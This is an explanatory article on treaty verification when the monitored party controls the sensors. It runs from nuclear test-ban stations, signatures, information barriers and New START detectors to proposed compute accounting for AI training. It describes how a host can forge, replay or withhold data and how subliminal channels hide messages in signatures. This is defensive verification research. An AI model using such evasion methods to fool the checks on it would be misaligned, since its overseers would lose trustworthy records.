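# Verifying arms control and AI compute when the host controls the monitoring sensors

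## What does it mean for the host to control the sensors?

The International Monitoring System is a worldwide network of stations that monitor the ground, the oceans and the atmosphere for signs of a nuclear explosion. Its radionuclide stations draw air through filters and measure the radioactivity of what they catch, and the staff who handle the filters answer to the host state. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which is responsible for the network, announced an April 2026 course in Dubna for the operators of Russia's eight radionuclide stations, organised with a monitoring service of the Russian defence ministry. The agenda in CTBTO's *Technical Training for Russian-Speaking Station Operators of Radionuclide Monitoring Stations* ranged from preparing filters to sending and authenticating the data.

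Russia therefore handles some of the evidence that would reveal a Russian nuclear test before it reaches Vienna. Such arrangements are common in arms control, and several proposals for agreements on artificial intelligence would extend them to data centres. In verification, one party to an agreement judges whether another is keeping it. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a briefing for the US Congress, separates verification from monitoring, which is the collection of data, and treats the final step as a political judgement because the data nearly always leave some doubt.

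The host is the party being observed, and the sensors stand on its site. The monitor is the party that wants assurance about the host's conduct. Papers on AI often call them the prover and the verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of possible methods, allows the prover to be either a company or a government. A government may have to answer for private firms on its territory, in which case "the host" is really two parties whose interests may differ.

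### Why hosts insist on control and monitors accept it

Secrecy matters most when the site is a weapons plant. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) distinguishes what a measurement reveals about the weapon from what an instrument incidentally picks up about the building and its procedures. A host has to guard against both kinds of disclosure. AI developers have similar concerns about their algorithms, user data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Even the location or capacity of a computing site can reveal strategic information, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. A foreign-built instrument beside nuclear material or inside a working data hall is also a safety problem.

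The test-ban treaty, in the text published by the CTBTO, also protects states' sovereignty. Verification must intrude as little as its purpose allows, and each state may shield sensitive sites that have nothing to do with the treaty. Host states own and operate the monitoring stations, under the authority of the organisation's Technical Secretariat. According to CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*, a host that signs a separate facility agreement undertakes to test, operate and maintain its station, supply its utilities and transmit its data. As of 2026, such agreements were in force with 42 of the 89 host states, including Russia, but China and the United States had not signed one.

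Monitors accept host control because the alternative is usually to watch from outside. A state can run satellites, radars and listening posts without permission (arms controllers call these national technical means), but Woolf points out that inspections and on-site sensors exist only within a treaty that the host has accepted. An imperfect sensor can still help, because a monitor doesn't need certainty. The United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if it expects to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Reciprocity also matters, since a state that keeps foreign staff out of its own stations can hardly insist on staffing those of other states.

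### The stages of control

"Control" of a sensor covers the powers to build it, install it, operate it, hold its recordings, transmit them, and stop the monitoring altogether. Different parties can hold these powers. The table illustrates them with hypothetical acts at a radionuclide station.

| Stage | What a host in control of it could do | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Supply a detector with a hidden mode that under-reports | Altered device |
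| Installing | Put the air intake where little of interest ever blows | False input |
| Operating | Measure a clean filter in place of the exposed one, or rework the electronics | False input, altered device |
| Holding the recordings | Edit or delete a measurement before anyone else has seen it | Altered data, silence |
| Transmitting | Send last month's clean reading as today's, or sit on today's for a week | Replay, delay |
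| Stopping | Cut the power or the line, or end the arrangement | Silence |

Protecting one stage does not protect the others. For example, a secure transmission line will accurately carry the measurement of a clean filter. This limits a claim in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, which reports on nearly two decades of work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and concludes that a complete technical solution is available. The paper assumes that a suitable system for acquiring the data exists, and deals only with later manipulation of the data. It therefore leaves out most of what could go wrong in building, installing and operating the system.

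The test-ban network has a different remedy for false input. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes comparing each station's signals with those from the rest of the system and watching for sudden changes in the background. A host that muffled one seismometer would still have to explain why stations abroad had registered the shock. An AI data centre has no equivalent to those stations, because no instrument in another country records what its chips are computing.

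### Forging evidence and withholding it

The host can forge evidence or withhold it. It forges evidence by feeding a sensor false inputs, altering the device or its data, or replaying old data, so that the monitor draws the wrong conclusion. It withholds evidence by delaying data or sending none, which leaves the monitor uninformed but not deceived. Engineers can make a forgery very hard to pass off, but no instrument can make a host send a file or keep the power on.

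A design can make withholding visible. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) lists among the principles of a family of Sandia sensors that every message carries a counter, which rises with each message. If the host drops an incriminating reading, the monitor sees message 412 arrive straight after message 410 and can ask what happened to the one between. Without the counter, the monitor would never learn that the reading had existed.

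It is harder to settle how much such a gap is worth as evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that other parties could presume it hides a substantive one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring AI training, likewise treats refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. But an innocent explanation is often available, because stations break down and hosts have a treaty right to protect unrelated secrets. The Dubna course has sessions on downtime and on restarting after a long outage. Shavit's design also assumes a covert adversary, one that will break the rules only if it can continue to look compliant. Such a host has reason to fear a suspicious gap, but that reason disappears if the host has decided to leave the arrangement, as some states have.

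### Authentication and certification

A device that sits on the host's site and reports to the monitor has to meet the different needs of both parties. Authentication is the process by which the monitor gains confidence that equipment and data are genuine. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) divides this into two requirements: the hardware and software must report accurately, and the data must come from the specified equipment, date from the designated period and have stayed unaltered since. Certification is the process by which the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe and leaks no secrets.

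Satisfying either the monitor or the host alone would be fairly easy, because each would trust a device that it had built at home and guarded until use. Each side therefore wants to be the last to handle the device, as MacArthur and colleagues put it, but only one can be. Procedures such as choosing randomly among identical copies reduce this conflict but don't remove it. The host demands total confidence while the monitor accepts "appropriate" confidence, though either can veto the design.

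The host and the monitor also object to each other's black boxes and secret keys. The host would have no way to tell what an encrypted message leaving a weapons plant contained. Inspectors in civilian nuclear safeguards have the opposite concern, that outsiders will read their messages. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, lists an adversary merely reading the messages as a threat. Where the host insists on reading everything, the monitor needs a method that lets anyone read a message but makes any change to it detectable.

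### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit in the file gives a quite different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

This makes a hash useful as a commitment. The host gives the monitor the hash of a record today but keeps the record itself. Months later, the monitor asks for the record, hashes it and compares the two hashes. If they match, the record is the one the host committed to. If the record is short enough for the monitor to find by hashing every possibility, the host adds a long random number before hashing. Shavit proposes that AI chips hash occasional snapshots of the model weights in their memory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*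 (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, while the host stores the traffic itself for as long as the agreement requires.

A commitment stops a host from changing a record undetected, but the host can still commit to a false log. The host can also claim, when challenged, that the file is lost. An agreement that relies on commitments therefore needs a rule for missing records, and the sensible rule is to count each one as a failed check.

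A digital signature ties data to a source. The sensor holds a private key, a secret number it uses to compute a signature for each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but producing one requires the private key. In the older method, both ends share one secret key, so anyone who can check a message can also forge one, which is awkward when dozens of states are involved. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended the public-key method for multilateral regimes. The private key is still in a box on the host's land, so the sensors Brotz describes have an enclosure that destroys the key when it detects tampering. The sensor then can't sign anything, so tampering that might have led to forged data stops the signed data instead.

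### Checking a sample of the records

Monitors can rarely check everything. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the host's records is false and that the monitor checks *s* of them at random. A single check misses the falsehood with probability 1 − *f*, and all *s* checks miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*s*. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*

With *f* at 1% and *s* at 300, the probability of detection is about 95%. Cankaya and colleagues give a stricter example, in which 3,200 checks detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% confidence. The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so 300 checks are enough whether the archive holds a hundred thousand records or ten billion.

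Random checks are less likely to find a false record when *f*, the fraction of false records, is small. If one record in a million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Shavit samples chips instead of records, and smaller training runs likewise require more checks. Suppose a host has 100,000 chips, and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run within a month of its end. They would have to examine about 24,300 chips a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For a run some 400 times larger, they would need to examine only about 60 a year.

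The formula also rests on assumptions that a host may be able to undermine. The sample has to be random and unknown to the host beforehand, which is why the host commits to its records before the monitor draws the sample. The records have to be complete, because no sample, however large, can include a computation that the host never recorded. Finally, the check has to detect every false record it examines. If it detects only half of them, *f* is effectively halved, and the 300 checks that gave 95% now give 78%.

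### Computing power as the thing to be counted

In AI, the proposal is to monitor computing power, or compute. The basic unit of equipment is the accelerator, a circuit board that carries an AI chip and its memory. Accelerators sit in servers, servers fill racks, racks make up a cluster, and a data centre houses clusters and their supporting infrastructure. The chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's weights by repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting the weights. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests.

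A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. We can convert between them if we know which chip is used. By Shavit's figures, Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would take 3,640 days, or about 87,000 chip-hours, to perform the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. Real runs need more chip-hours because chips don't work at full capacity throughout.

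The case for counting compute is that it is easier to verify than models, data or algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that nobody, including developers, can yet reliably verify the inner workings of a frontier model. Large-scale compute can be counted, it needs buildings and power, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The total compute used in training has also tracked how capable the resulting models are. This argument covers only the largest projects, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. It would weaken if large training runs stopped producing the most advanced models. Counting compute also does not control the spread of a finished model, because anyone who has its weights can copy them undetected.

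An outside observer can't tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one, since both use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so the monitor has to rely on the host's own records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method for doing this called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the monitor verifies the entries, and the host then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. For example, ten thousand H100s running for thirty days supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the monitor can confirm 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 are enough to train GPT-3 twice, but far too few for a run of 10^26 FLOP. This method doesn't count chips in data centres that the monitor doesn't know about.

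## How can a reading be trusted once it leaves a sensor on the host's site?

Compute accounting would depend on records that the host handles. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories faced an earlier form of this problem in the early 1970s, with unattended seismic stations that would send data from Soviet soil to the United States to check compliance with a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. Gustavus Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, describes two requirements that were hard to reconcile. The Soviet Union had to be able to read every message, to check that the stations sent only what the treaty allowed, and the United States had to be sure that the Soviet Union could not forge one.

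Military practice at the time met only the second requirement. The sender opened a sealed packet containing a random string of symbols, added the string to the message and encrypted them together. The receiver decrypted the message and compared its string with the one in a matching packet. Without the encryption, an enemy could have moved the string from a genuine message to a false one. The seismic stations needed authentication without secrecy, and Simmons believes they were the first application to need it.

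### A secret-key authenticator

In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues proposed leaving the data readable and adding a short encrypted authenticator, now called a message authentication code. The sensor and the monitor share a secret key. In a very similar method that the US Federal Reserve later used for money transfers, the sender divides the message into blocks of 64 bits (0s or 1s), combines the first block with a secret starting value and encrypts the result. The sender then combines that output with the second block, encrypts again, and continues to the end of the message. The last 64 bits are the authenticator. They depend on every bit of the message, so a host that alters a reading has to guess the new authenticator, with a one in 2^64 chance of being right.

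This satisfied the monitor, but the host had reason to object. The authenticator looks like noise without the key, so the host couldn't tell if the monitor had built the sensor to send something else in its place, such as notes on nearby military traffic. If the host had the key in advance, it could check the authenticator but also forge one. Simmons's compromise was to give the host each key after the message had been sent. The host could then recompute the authenticator from the plain data and compare it with the one sent. To hide a message, the monitor would have needed to find a key that turned innocent data into that message. This is as hard as the problem the host would have to solve to forge a reading, so both sides could trust the system for the same reason.

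The sensor could also change keys often, which shortened the host's wait to about the time a signal takes to make a round trip by satellite. But some wait remained, so by the time the host could discover anything hidden in a message, the message had already left the country.

### Public keys and readable messages

Public-key cryptography, which appeared in the open literature a few years later, removed the wait. In Simmons's design, the United States would put a sensor and a private key that only it knew in a borehole, in a package that would destroy the key if anyone tampered with it. The sensor would encrypt each whole message with the private key, and anyone with the public key could decrypt it. The Soviet Union could hold each message in a buffer, confirm that it contained only the agreed data, and then release it.

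Each message would also contain the station's number, the date, the time and a message number as agreed identifiers. These make a forgery recognisable, because any string the host invents will decrypt to something, but almost never to a message with the right identifiers. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which 16 zeros follow 48 bits of data. A random string from the host would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to a message that ends in 16 zeros and so passing as genuine.

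Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* describes a reciprocal arrangement, with American seismometers in the Soviet Union and Soviet ones in the United States. The signed data would go to both countries and perhaps to a United Nations site.

But the monitor knows the private key, so it could have written an incriminating message itself. If the host calls the message a fabrication, the monitor can't prove otherwise. This matters a good deal if the monitor has to persuade its allies or the United Nations, but not if it plans to respond alone. Simmons's example of responding alone is the American return to atmospheric testing in 1962, after the Soviet Union had broken a joint moratorium the year before.

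### One channel for each party

Simmons's answer was to add an arbiter, a third party that may later have to judge a dispute. Sandia considered combining keys from the host, the monitor and the arbiter into one key that none of them knew, but trusting the equipment proved difficult in practice. Sandia settled on a scheme that chains separate channels together. Each party builds its own encryption unit and loads it with a private key that nobody else knows. The first unit encrypts the sensor's data, and each of the other two encrypts the output of the unit before it. The parties share their public keys and can use different algorithms and key lengths.

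This toy example uses RSA, the public-key method of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, with tiny numbers. Suppose a sensor reports ground movement on a scale from 0 to 9, and the parties have agreed to put a 1 in front of every genuine reading, so a reading of 4 becomes 14. Each unit raises the number it receives to a secret power, divides by a public number and passes on the remainder. Anyone can reverse a step by cubing the result and taking the remainder again.

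| Unit | Receives | Secret step | Passes on | Public check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's | 14 | 7th power, remainder after dividing by 33 | 20 | 20³ leaves 14 |
| Monitor's | 20 | 27th power, remainder after dividing by 55 | 15 | 15³ leaves 20 |
| Arbiter's | 15 | 43rd power, remainder after dividing by 85 | 60 | 60³ leaves 15 |

The station transmits 60. Any party can work back from 60 through 15 and 20 to 14, check that the first digit is 1, and accept 4 as the reading. If someone on the line replaces 60 with 2, the same steps give 8, 17 and 29, and the parties reject 29 because it doesn't start with 1.

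Now suppose that a 4 is evidence of a nuclear test, and the host would rather report a 2. It can put the message 12 through its own unit's step, and a colluding arbiter can supply the third step. They can't do the second, because only the monitor knows the power 27. (In the toy, anyone could find the secret powers by splitting 33, 55 and 85 into their prime factors. Real keys use numbers far too large to factor in practice. A real message also needs a longer mark than a single digit, since a third of all possible toy messages start with a 1 followed by another digit.)

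The 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* makes four claims for this scheme. Every participant can always read all of the data. No party or group of parties can produce a forgery that the remaining parties won't detect. No party acting alone can weaken the others' confidence in the data. Arbiters can satisfy themselves by logic that the data are authentic. The third claim holds even if the host publishes its own private key to disown an awkward message, because the other two private keys are still secret.

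Simmons qualifies the claim about arbiters. An arbiter can certify only that a message could have come from the authorised sensor under the agreed procedure, though the parties can make the chance of any other origin as small as they like. If the host and the arbiter conspire, the monitor still knows which messages are genuine but can't convince outsiders. This leaves it no worse off than it would be with a single public-key channel. The security is also computational, so it would fail if somebody found a fast way to break the ciphers.

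None of the four claims guarantees that data will keep coming. The units are connected in series, so the host can stop all output by switching off its own unit.

### Hiding information in a signature

In all these designs, the host protects itself by decrypting messages and checking that they contain only the agreed data. Simmons discovered that a message can pass this check and still carry secret information. Suppose the sensor has two private keys, and the same public key correctly decrypts messages made with either. The host decrypts a message and finds only seismic data. The monitor encrypts the same data with each private key to see which one the sensor used, and reads the first key as 0 and the second as 1. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. Detecting it may be as hard for the host as breaking the cipher.

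Some signature schemes have room for much more than one bit. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, each signature uses a fresh random number *r*. The signature on a message *m* is a pair of numbers, *x* and *y*. The sensor calculates *x* from *r* and then chooses *y* so that

*m* = *ux* + *ry*

where *u* is the private key and both sides are remainders after division by a public number. A sensor can use a secret message as *r*. The monitor, which built the sensor and knows *u*, can solve the equation for *r*, while to everyone else *r* is just the random number that the scheme calls for.

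As a toy example, suppose the scheme takes remainders after division by 22, the private key is 6, and the sensor hides the number 3 in its signature on the message 15. With 23 and 5 as the scheme's other public numbers, *x* is the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10. The sensor picks *y* = 7 because 6 × 10 + 3 × 7 = 81, which leaves the message, 15, when divided by 22. The host sees a valid signature, (10, 7). The monitor subtracts 6 × 10 from 15 to get −45, which is equivalent to 21, and divides by 7 to recover the hidden 3. Simmons calculates that such a channel can carry as many hidden bits as the open message contains.

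Subliminal channels came out of work on a plan for counting missiles, in which the United States would have been the host. Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a procedure to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos, without learning which silos held them. A Soviet planner who knew which silos were full could have aimed only at those. The sensors' messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States couldn't forge. Those signatures could have carried hidden data, and ten bits are enough to identify any one of 1,000 silos. Even a channel of one or two bits per message would have been dangerous, because a sensor could spread the ten bits over several messages.

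The United States never used the plan. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons attributed this to the high cost, not to the flaw he had found. His discovery still undermined a basic assumption of authentication without secrecy, that a host can rule out hidden content by reading the message.

One response was to let the host alter the messages slightly. In *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, Desmedt (1988) proposed an "active warden", a role that the host country could play. The sensor sends its message and then proves that it knows the private key by answering random questions from the monitor. The host stands between them and multiplies the sensor's numbers by random numbers of its own. This removes any pattern the sensor had built into them, but the answers still pass the monitor's check.

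In this version the proof convinces only the monitor, and only during the exchange, so it can't be used to settle a dispute before an arbiter. It also requires a live exchange for every message. Desmedt therefore added a version for lasting signatures, in which the sensor and the host choose the random number together. The sensor commits to one number, the host supplies another, and the signature uses their product, so the sensor can't control the result. Desmedt concedes that it is less practical. In both versions, a sensor can still hide information in the timing of its messages or in small variations of the transmitted signal. Desmedt refers to a separate remedy by Simmons for this. A sensor could also signal one bit by breaking off the exchange, but the host would see this.

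### Signing data in the test-ban network

International Monitoring System stations belong to the host state, unlike Simmons's seismic station. Sandia's 1996 report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, compared the effects of signing data at different places in the network, or not signing it at all, and recommended that all critical stations authenticate their data.

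Where a reading is signed matters because a signature protects data only from the moment of signing. If a seismometer signs inside its borehole, the host has to get into the borehole to change a reading. If a computer in the station building signs instead, the host can alter the signal on the cable from the borehole. If a national data centre signs its stations' data, the host's staff can change the data before it reaches the centre.

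Older stations make signing at the sensor harder. Herrington's *Data surety demonstrations* summarises tests of authentication hardware for the network, both in a new system and as an addition to existing equipment. An added unit protects only what passes through it, so an old sensor and its cable may remain exposed. The hardware authenticated commands to the station as well as data from it. A forged command could do as much harm as a forged reading, for example by lowering a sensor's sensitivity before a test.

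The private key stays in the station, so somebody has to vouch that the matching public key belongs to that station. Otherwise the host could register its own key and use it to sign invented data. Omura describes the usual remedy, a trusted certification centre that signs each public key with the centre's own key. Herrington's demonstrations included a system for managing the keys for both data and commands.

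Tamper detection of the kind Simmons proposed covers only the package that holds the key, not the sensor's surroundings. At a radionuclide station, for example, it would not detect a swapped filter.

Tamper detection may also fail. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, call systems that depend on a secret key brittle, because a single leak defeats them completely. A host that extracted the key without setting off the alarm could put a valid signature on any data it chose. Pierson and Robertson think that sophisticated adversaries have a good chance of extracting keys from equipment they can physically reach, especially if they had access while it was being made. They found that identifying a component instead by physical features that are hard to copy requires much more data processing.

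### Letting the host review signed data

The host of a warhead site may accept sensors but insist on inspecting their data before anything leaves. But if the host is allowed to edit the data, the monitor can't tell a legitimate deletion from a falsified reading. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a device under development for this situation, the Red Box. It collects data from a set of sensors, checks that the data come from authentic monitoring equipment, signs them, and passes them to the host. The host reviews the data, redacts them if necessary, and forwards the rest to the monitor. The Red Box uses both secret-key and public-key cryptography, and the parties can add or remove sensors.

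If the device signs data before the host reviews it, the host never handles unsigned data, but an ordinary signature on a whole file becomes invalid as soon as the host blacks out one word. A general solution is to hash each field of a record separately and sign the list of hashes. To redact a field, the host removes it but leaves its hash on the list. The monitor hashes the fields it receives, compares them with the list and checks the signature. This shows the monitor that those fields are original and that one is missing, but not what the missing one contained. As with any commitment to a short record, the device has to add a random number to a short field, such as a serial number, before hashing it.

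A host that can redact any field can hide the one that reveals a violation, so the agreement has to specify in advance which fields the host may redact. For instance, it might let the host hide a building's number but not the time or result of a measurement.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature on a radiation reading shows that a particular detector produced it and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the object in front of the detector was a warhead rather than another radioactive source. The monitor needs other evidence to establish that, such as a seal on a container, a camera or an inspector's visit.

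A signature also doesn't show that the host has delivered everything. Simmons's messages contain identifiers that help with this, and that the host can't alter without spoiling the message. The message number reveals missing messages and old readings that the host has sent again. The signed time shows whether a message arrived late, and the station's number prevents the host from passing off data from a quiet region as data from a test site.

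Message numbers reveal a gap only when a later message arrives. If the host cuts the line after message 410, the monitor cannot tell whether the sensor produced message 411. The sensor therefore has to report on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has happened, so that the monitor notices as soon as a report is overdue.

The monitor also can't tell from a gap in the data what caused it. Even when a package has erased its key, an intruder may have opened it or its tamper switch may have been faulty. If the station keeps a signed copy of its data, the host can address suspicion about a gap by delivering the missing messages later. When several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data in August 2019, message numbers could at most have shown which readings were missing.

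## How can an inspector trust a device the host supplies, stores or operates?

A valid signature doesn't help the monitor if the host has altered the device that produces it. When the device measures a nuclear warhead, the host also has strong reasons to keep the device in its possession.

Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector that counts the rays at each energy produces a spectrum, which reveals the isotopes in an object and their proportions. The host and inspectors can study the spectrum of nuclear waste or spent fuel together. But a warhead's spectrum contains design secrets, and an instrument that has recorded it may still hold traces of it. In *Defining the Questions*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues list the rules they expect hosts to insist on. Under these rules, the host supplies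 and handles the measurement system. Components that have recorded classified information never leave the host country, and inspectors may not analyse them. Inspectors may watch and give instructions, but only under an agreed procedure.

### Turning a secret spectrum into a yes or no

An information barrier is a combination of hardware and procedures that reveals only an agreed, non-sensitive result from a sensitive measurement. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) describes a typical design. The host places a closed container beside a gamma detector and a set of neutron counters. Electronics inside a shielded enclosure analyse the signals and compare the results with negotiated thresholds. The inspectors see only a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure.

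Suppose the light turns green when an object contains more than 2 kilograms of plutonium and at least 93% of that plutonium is the isotope plutonium-239. A 4-kilogram component with 94% plutonium-239 and a 3-kilogram one with 96% both pass, so the inspectors can't determine an object's exact mass or composition from the green light. If someone opens the enclosure during a measurement, a watchdog circuit shuts the system down and erases the data. The shielding also blocks outside radio signals, so the host can't easily use them to switch the device into a hidden mode.

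The barrier also hides the data that would expose a dishonest instrument. A green light that the host has rigged looks the same as one produced by a correct measurement. Kouzes and Fuller's design therefore has a secure mode for classified objects and an open mode in which inspectors measure non-secret radioactive sources and see all the data. Tests in open mode can reveal a broken or badly designed system, but not a feature that operates only in secure mode.

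A host can avoid needing the barrier by processing the material before inspection. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) considers starting inspections only once the material has no properties that could reveal weapon secrets. Inspectors can then measure it openly, but they no longer have physical evidence that it came from a weapon.

### Who supplies the equipment

In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz treats equipment as supplied by the party that last had sole control of it. A commercial detector that the host bought and stored until the inspection is therefore host-supplied, regardless of who made it. This classification affects what each side has to check.

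| Equipment | What the host must check | What the monitor must check |
|---|---|---|
| Host-supplied | Little, since it built or bought the device under its own security rules | That the device measures correctly and has no hidden functions |
| Monitor-supplied | That the device is safe near weapons and neither keeps nor sends secrets | That the host did not alter the device while examining or storing it |
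| Jointly built | That each finished copy matches the shared design and leaks nothing | That each copy matches the design and stays unaltered until use |

Most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use equipment that the agency designs and the host then certifies, according to MacArthur and colleagues. For warhead inspections, they prefer that both sides develop the equipment jointly and each keep an identical reference copy. The monitor then knows the design thoroughly, but it still has to trust the particular device in the host's building.

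Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, suggest dividing the device into modules. Each party would supply the modules that matter most to it, using a method that lets the other party trust them too. For instance, the monitor might supply the module that signs results, and the host the one that erases secrets. Benz and Tolk think this could be a major breakthrough, though they acknowledge programmable parts make the problem harder.

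### New START's rules for a neutron detector

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, let inspectors at a missile base count the warheads on a missile they chose. If the host said an object on the front of the missile was not nuclear, the host could prove this with a neutron detector, under detailed rules in the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*. The detector had to show only an absence of neutrons, so the measurement revealed nothing about a warhead's design.

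If the monitor supplied the detectors, it first delivered a sample of each model, and the host had 30 days to say whether it would allow their use. The earlier START treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission had adopted a similar rule. The monitor then brought one to three sets to the airport or other point of entry. The host had eight hours to examine them and could partly dismantle them, as long as it did no damage and the monitor's representatives were present. Between inspections the sets stayed in a secure room on the host's territory, in the monitor's tamper-proof containers and under its seals, and nobody could open the containers unless both parties were there.

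When inspectors arrived, they looked for signs of tampering, chose a set and had up to four hours to test it. Two readings of the background radiation had to differ by no more than 30% of their average. The detector's sensitivity to a small neutron source had to be within 15% of the value measured in the laboratory. At the missile base, the inspectors chose the point on the object to measure, told the host's escort where to put the detector, and watched the escort take the readings.

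The escort measured the background at least 50 metres from the missile, and the two sides calculated a comparison number from the average count *B*:

comparison number = *B* + 4√*B*, rounded up

With a background of 100 counts, the comparison number was 140. An object that averaged 140 counts or fewer counted as non-nuclear under the treaty. Random variation would very rarely push a non-nuclear object's average above 140. If an object's average was above 140, the inspectors recorded this in their report.

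The host could supply the detectors if both parties agreed, and most of the rules then applied with the roles reversed. The monitor received the sample, had 30 days to respond, and could partly dismantle the sets and seal them. However, if none of the host's sets worked, the inspectors recorded this and carried on without a detector, and the host had to explain the likely cause. When the monitor supplied the sets, its inspectors could use a spare they had brought if none worked and the seals were intact.

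The host always supplied the satellite receivers that inspectors used to confirm the location of a missile silo. Inspectors tested two receivers at two known points; they chose one point and the host chose the other. The readings had to be accurate to within 12 seconds of arc, which is about 370 metres in latitude. The inspectors then sealed the receivers for the journey, and both states promised not to interfere with the satellite signals.

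These procedures mainly tested whether the equipment worked. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, note that the procedures included little or no testing of the software in the detector's counter. (The paper also describes the 30 days as notice before an inspection, but in the annex it is the deadline for the reply about a sample.) This weakness mattered less for a simple neutron count than it would for a measurement of the warhead itself. Each state could make ten inspections of this type a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet*, until Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

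### Prototypes and exercises

In the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA sought a way for the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while it still had classified properties. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) counts 98 trilateral events over six years. The main technical result was a system called AVNG, which combined neutron counting and gamma spectrometry behind an information barrier. According to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, AVNG tested for the presence of plutonium, its isotopic composition and its mass.

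All three parties took part in the initial design of AVNG. The United States paid for the final system, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute, built it and demonstrated it in Russia, according to Smith's *AVNG*. The demonstration was in 2009, years after political changes in both countries had ended the initiative. AVNG was evidence that a weapons laboratory could build an information barrier to a specification agreed with a rival and an international agency, but weaker evidence that inspectors could trust the result, because the host had built the device and ran the demonstration. MacArthur and colleagues count AVNG as only a partial demonstration of joint development.

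The United Kingdom and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, began working on the problem in 2007. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and Britons playing the inspectors. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the weapon, so no real secrets were at risk. The two countries also built a prototype information barrier that checked a gamma spectrum and showed a red or green light. The exercises suggested that a host could give inspectors useful access without exposing sensitive information, but they didn't settle how inspectors could authenticate equipment that had been in the host's possession.

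The work continued in a four-country partnership with the United States and Sweden, launched in 2015. Hiroshima for Peace reports that the partners held a multilateral exercise in 2017. In 2022 they held a demonstration on how hosts and inspectors gain confidence in hardware, software and data. In 2024, Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication an open problem in arms control.

### Comparing warheads without revealing them

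An attribute test has another weakness, which is that a suitable lump of plutonium could pass as a warhead. Comparing the object with a known warhead is stricter. In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to do this with a zero-knowledge protocol, an idea from cryptography in which one party proves a claim without revealing anything else. (Cryptographers also use such proofs for claims about computations.)

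In this method, the host secretly loads detectors with counts, and neutrons then pass through the object into them. Suppose three detectors behind a genuine warhead would register 300, 700 and 500 neutrons. The host loads them with 700, 300 and 500. After measuring a genuine warhead, every detector shows about 1,000, and the inspector sees only random variation around that number. If 600 neutrons pass through a fake to the first detector, that detector shows about 1,300.

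A dishonest host could load the detectors to match a fake warhead. To catch this, the inspector has the host present several objects and several sets of loaded detectors, then chooses which to pair. If there is one genuine warhead, one fake, and a set of detectors tailored to each, a random pairing will be wrong half the time and expose the fraud. After ten independent rounds, the host has about one chance in 1,000 of escaping detection.

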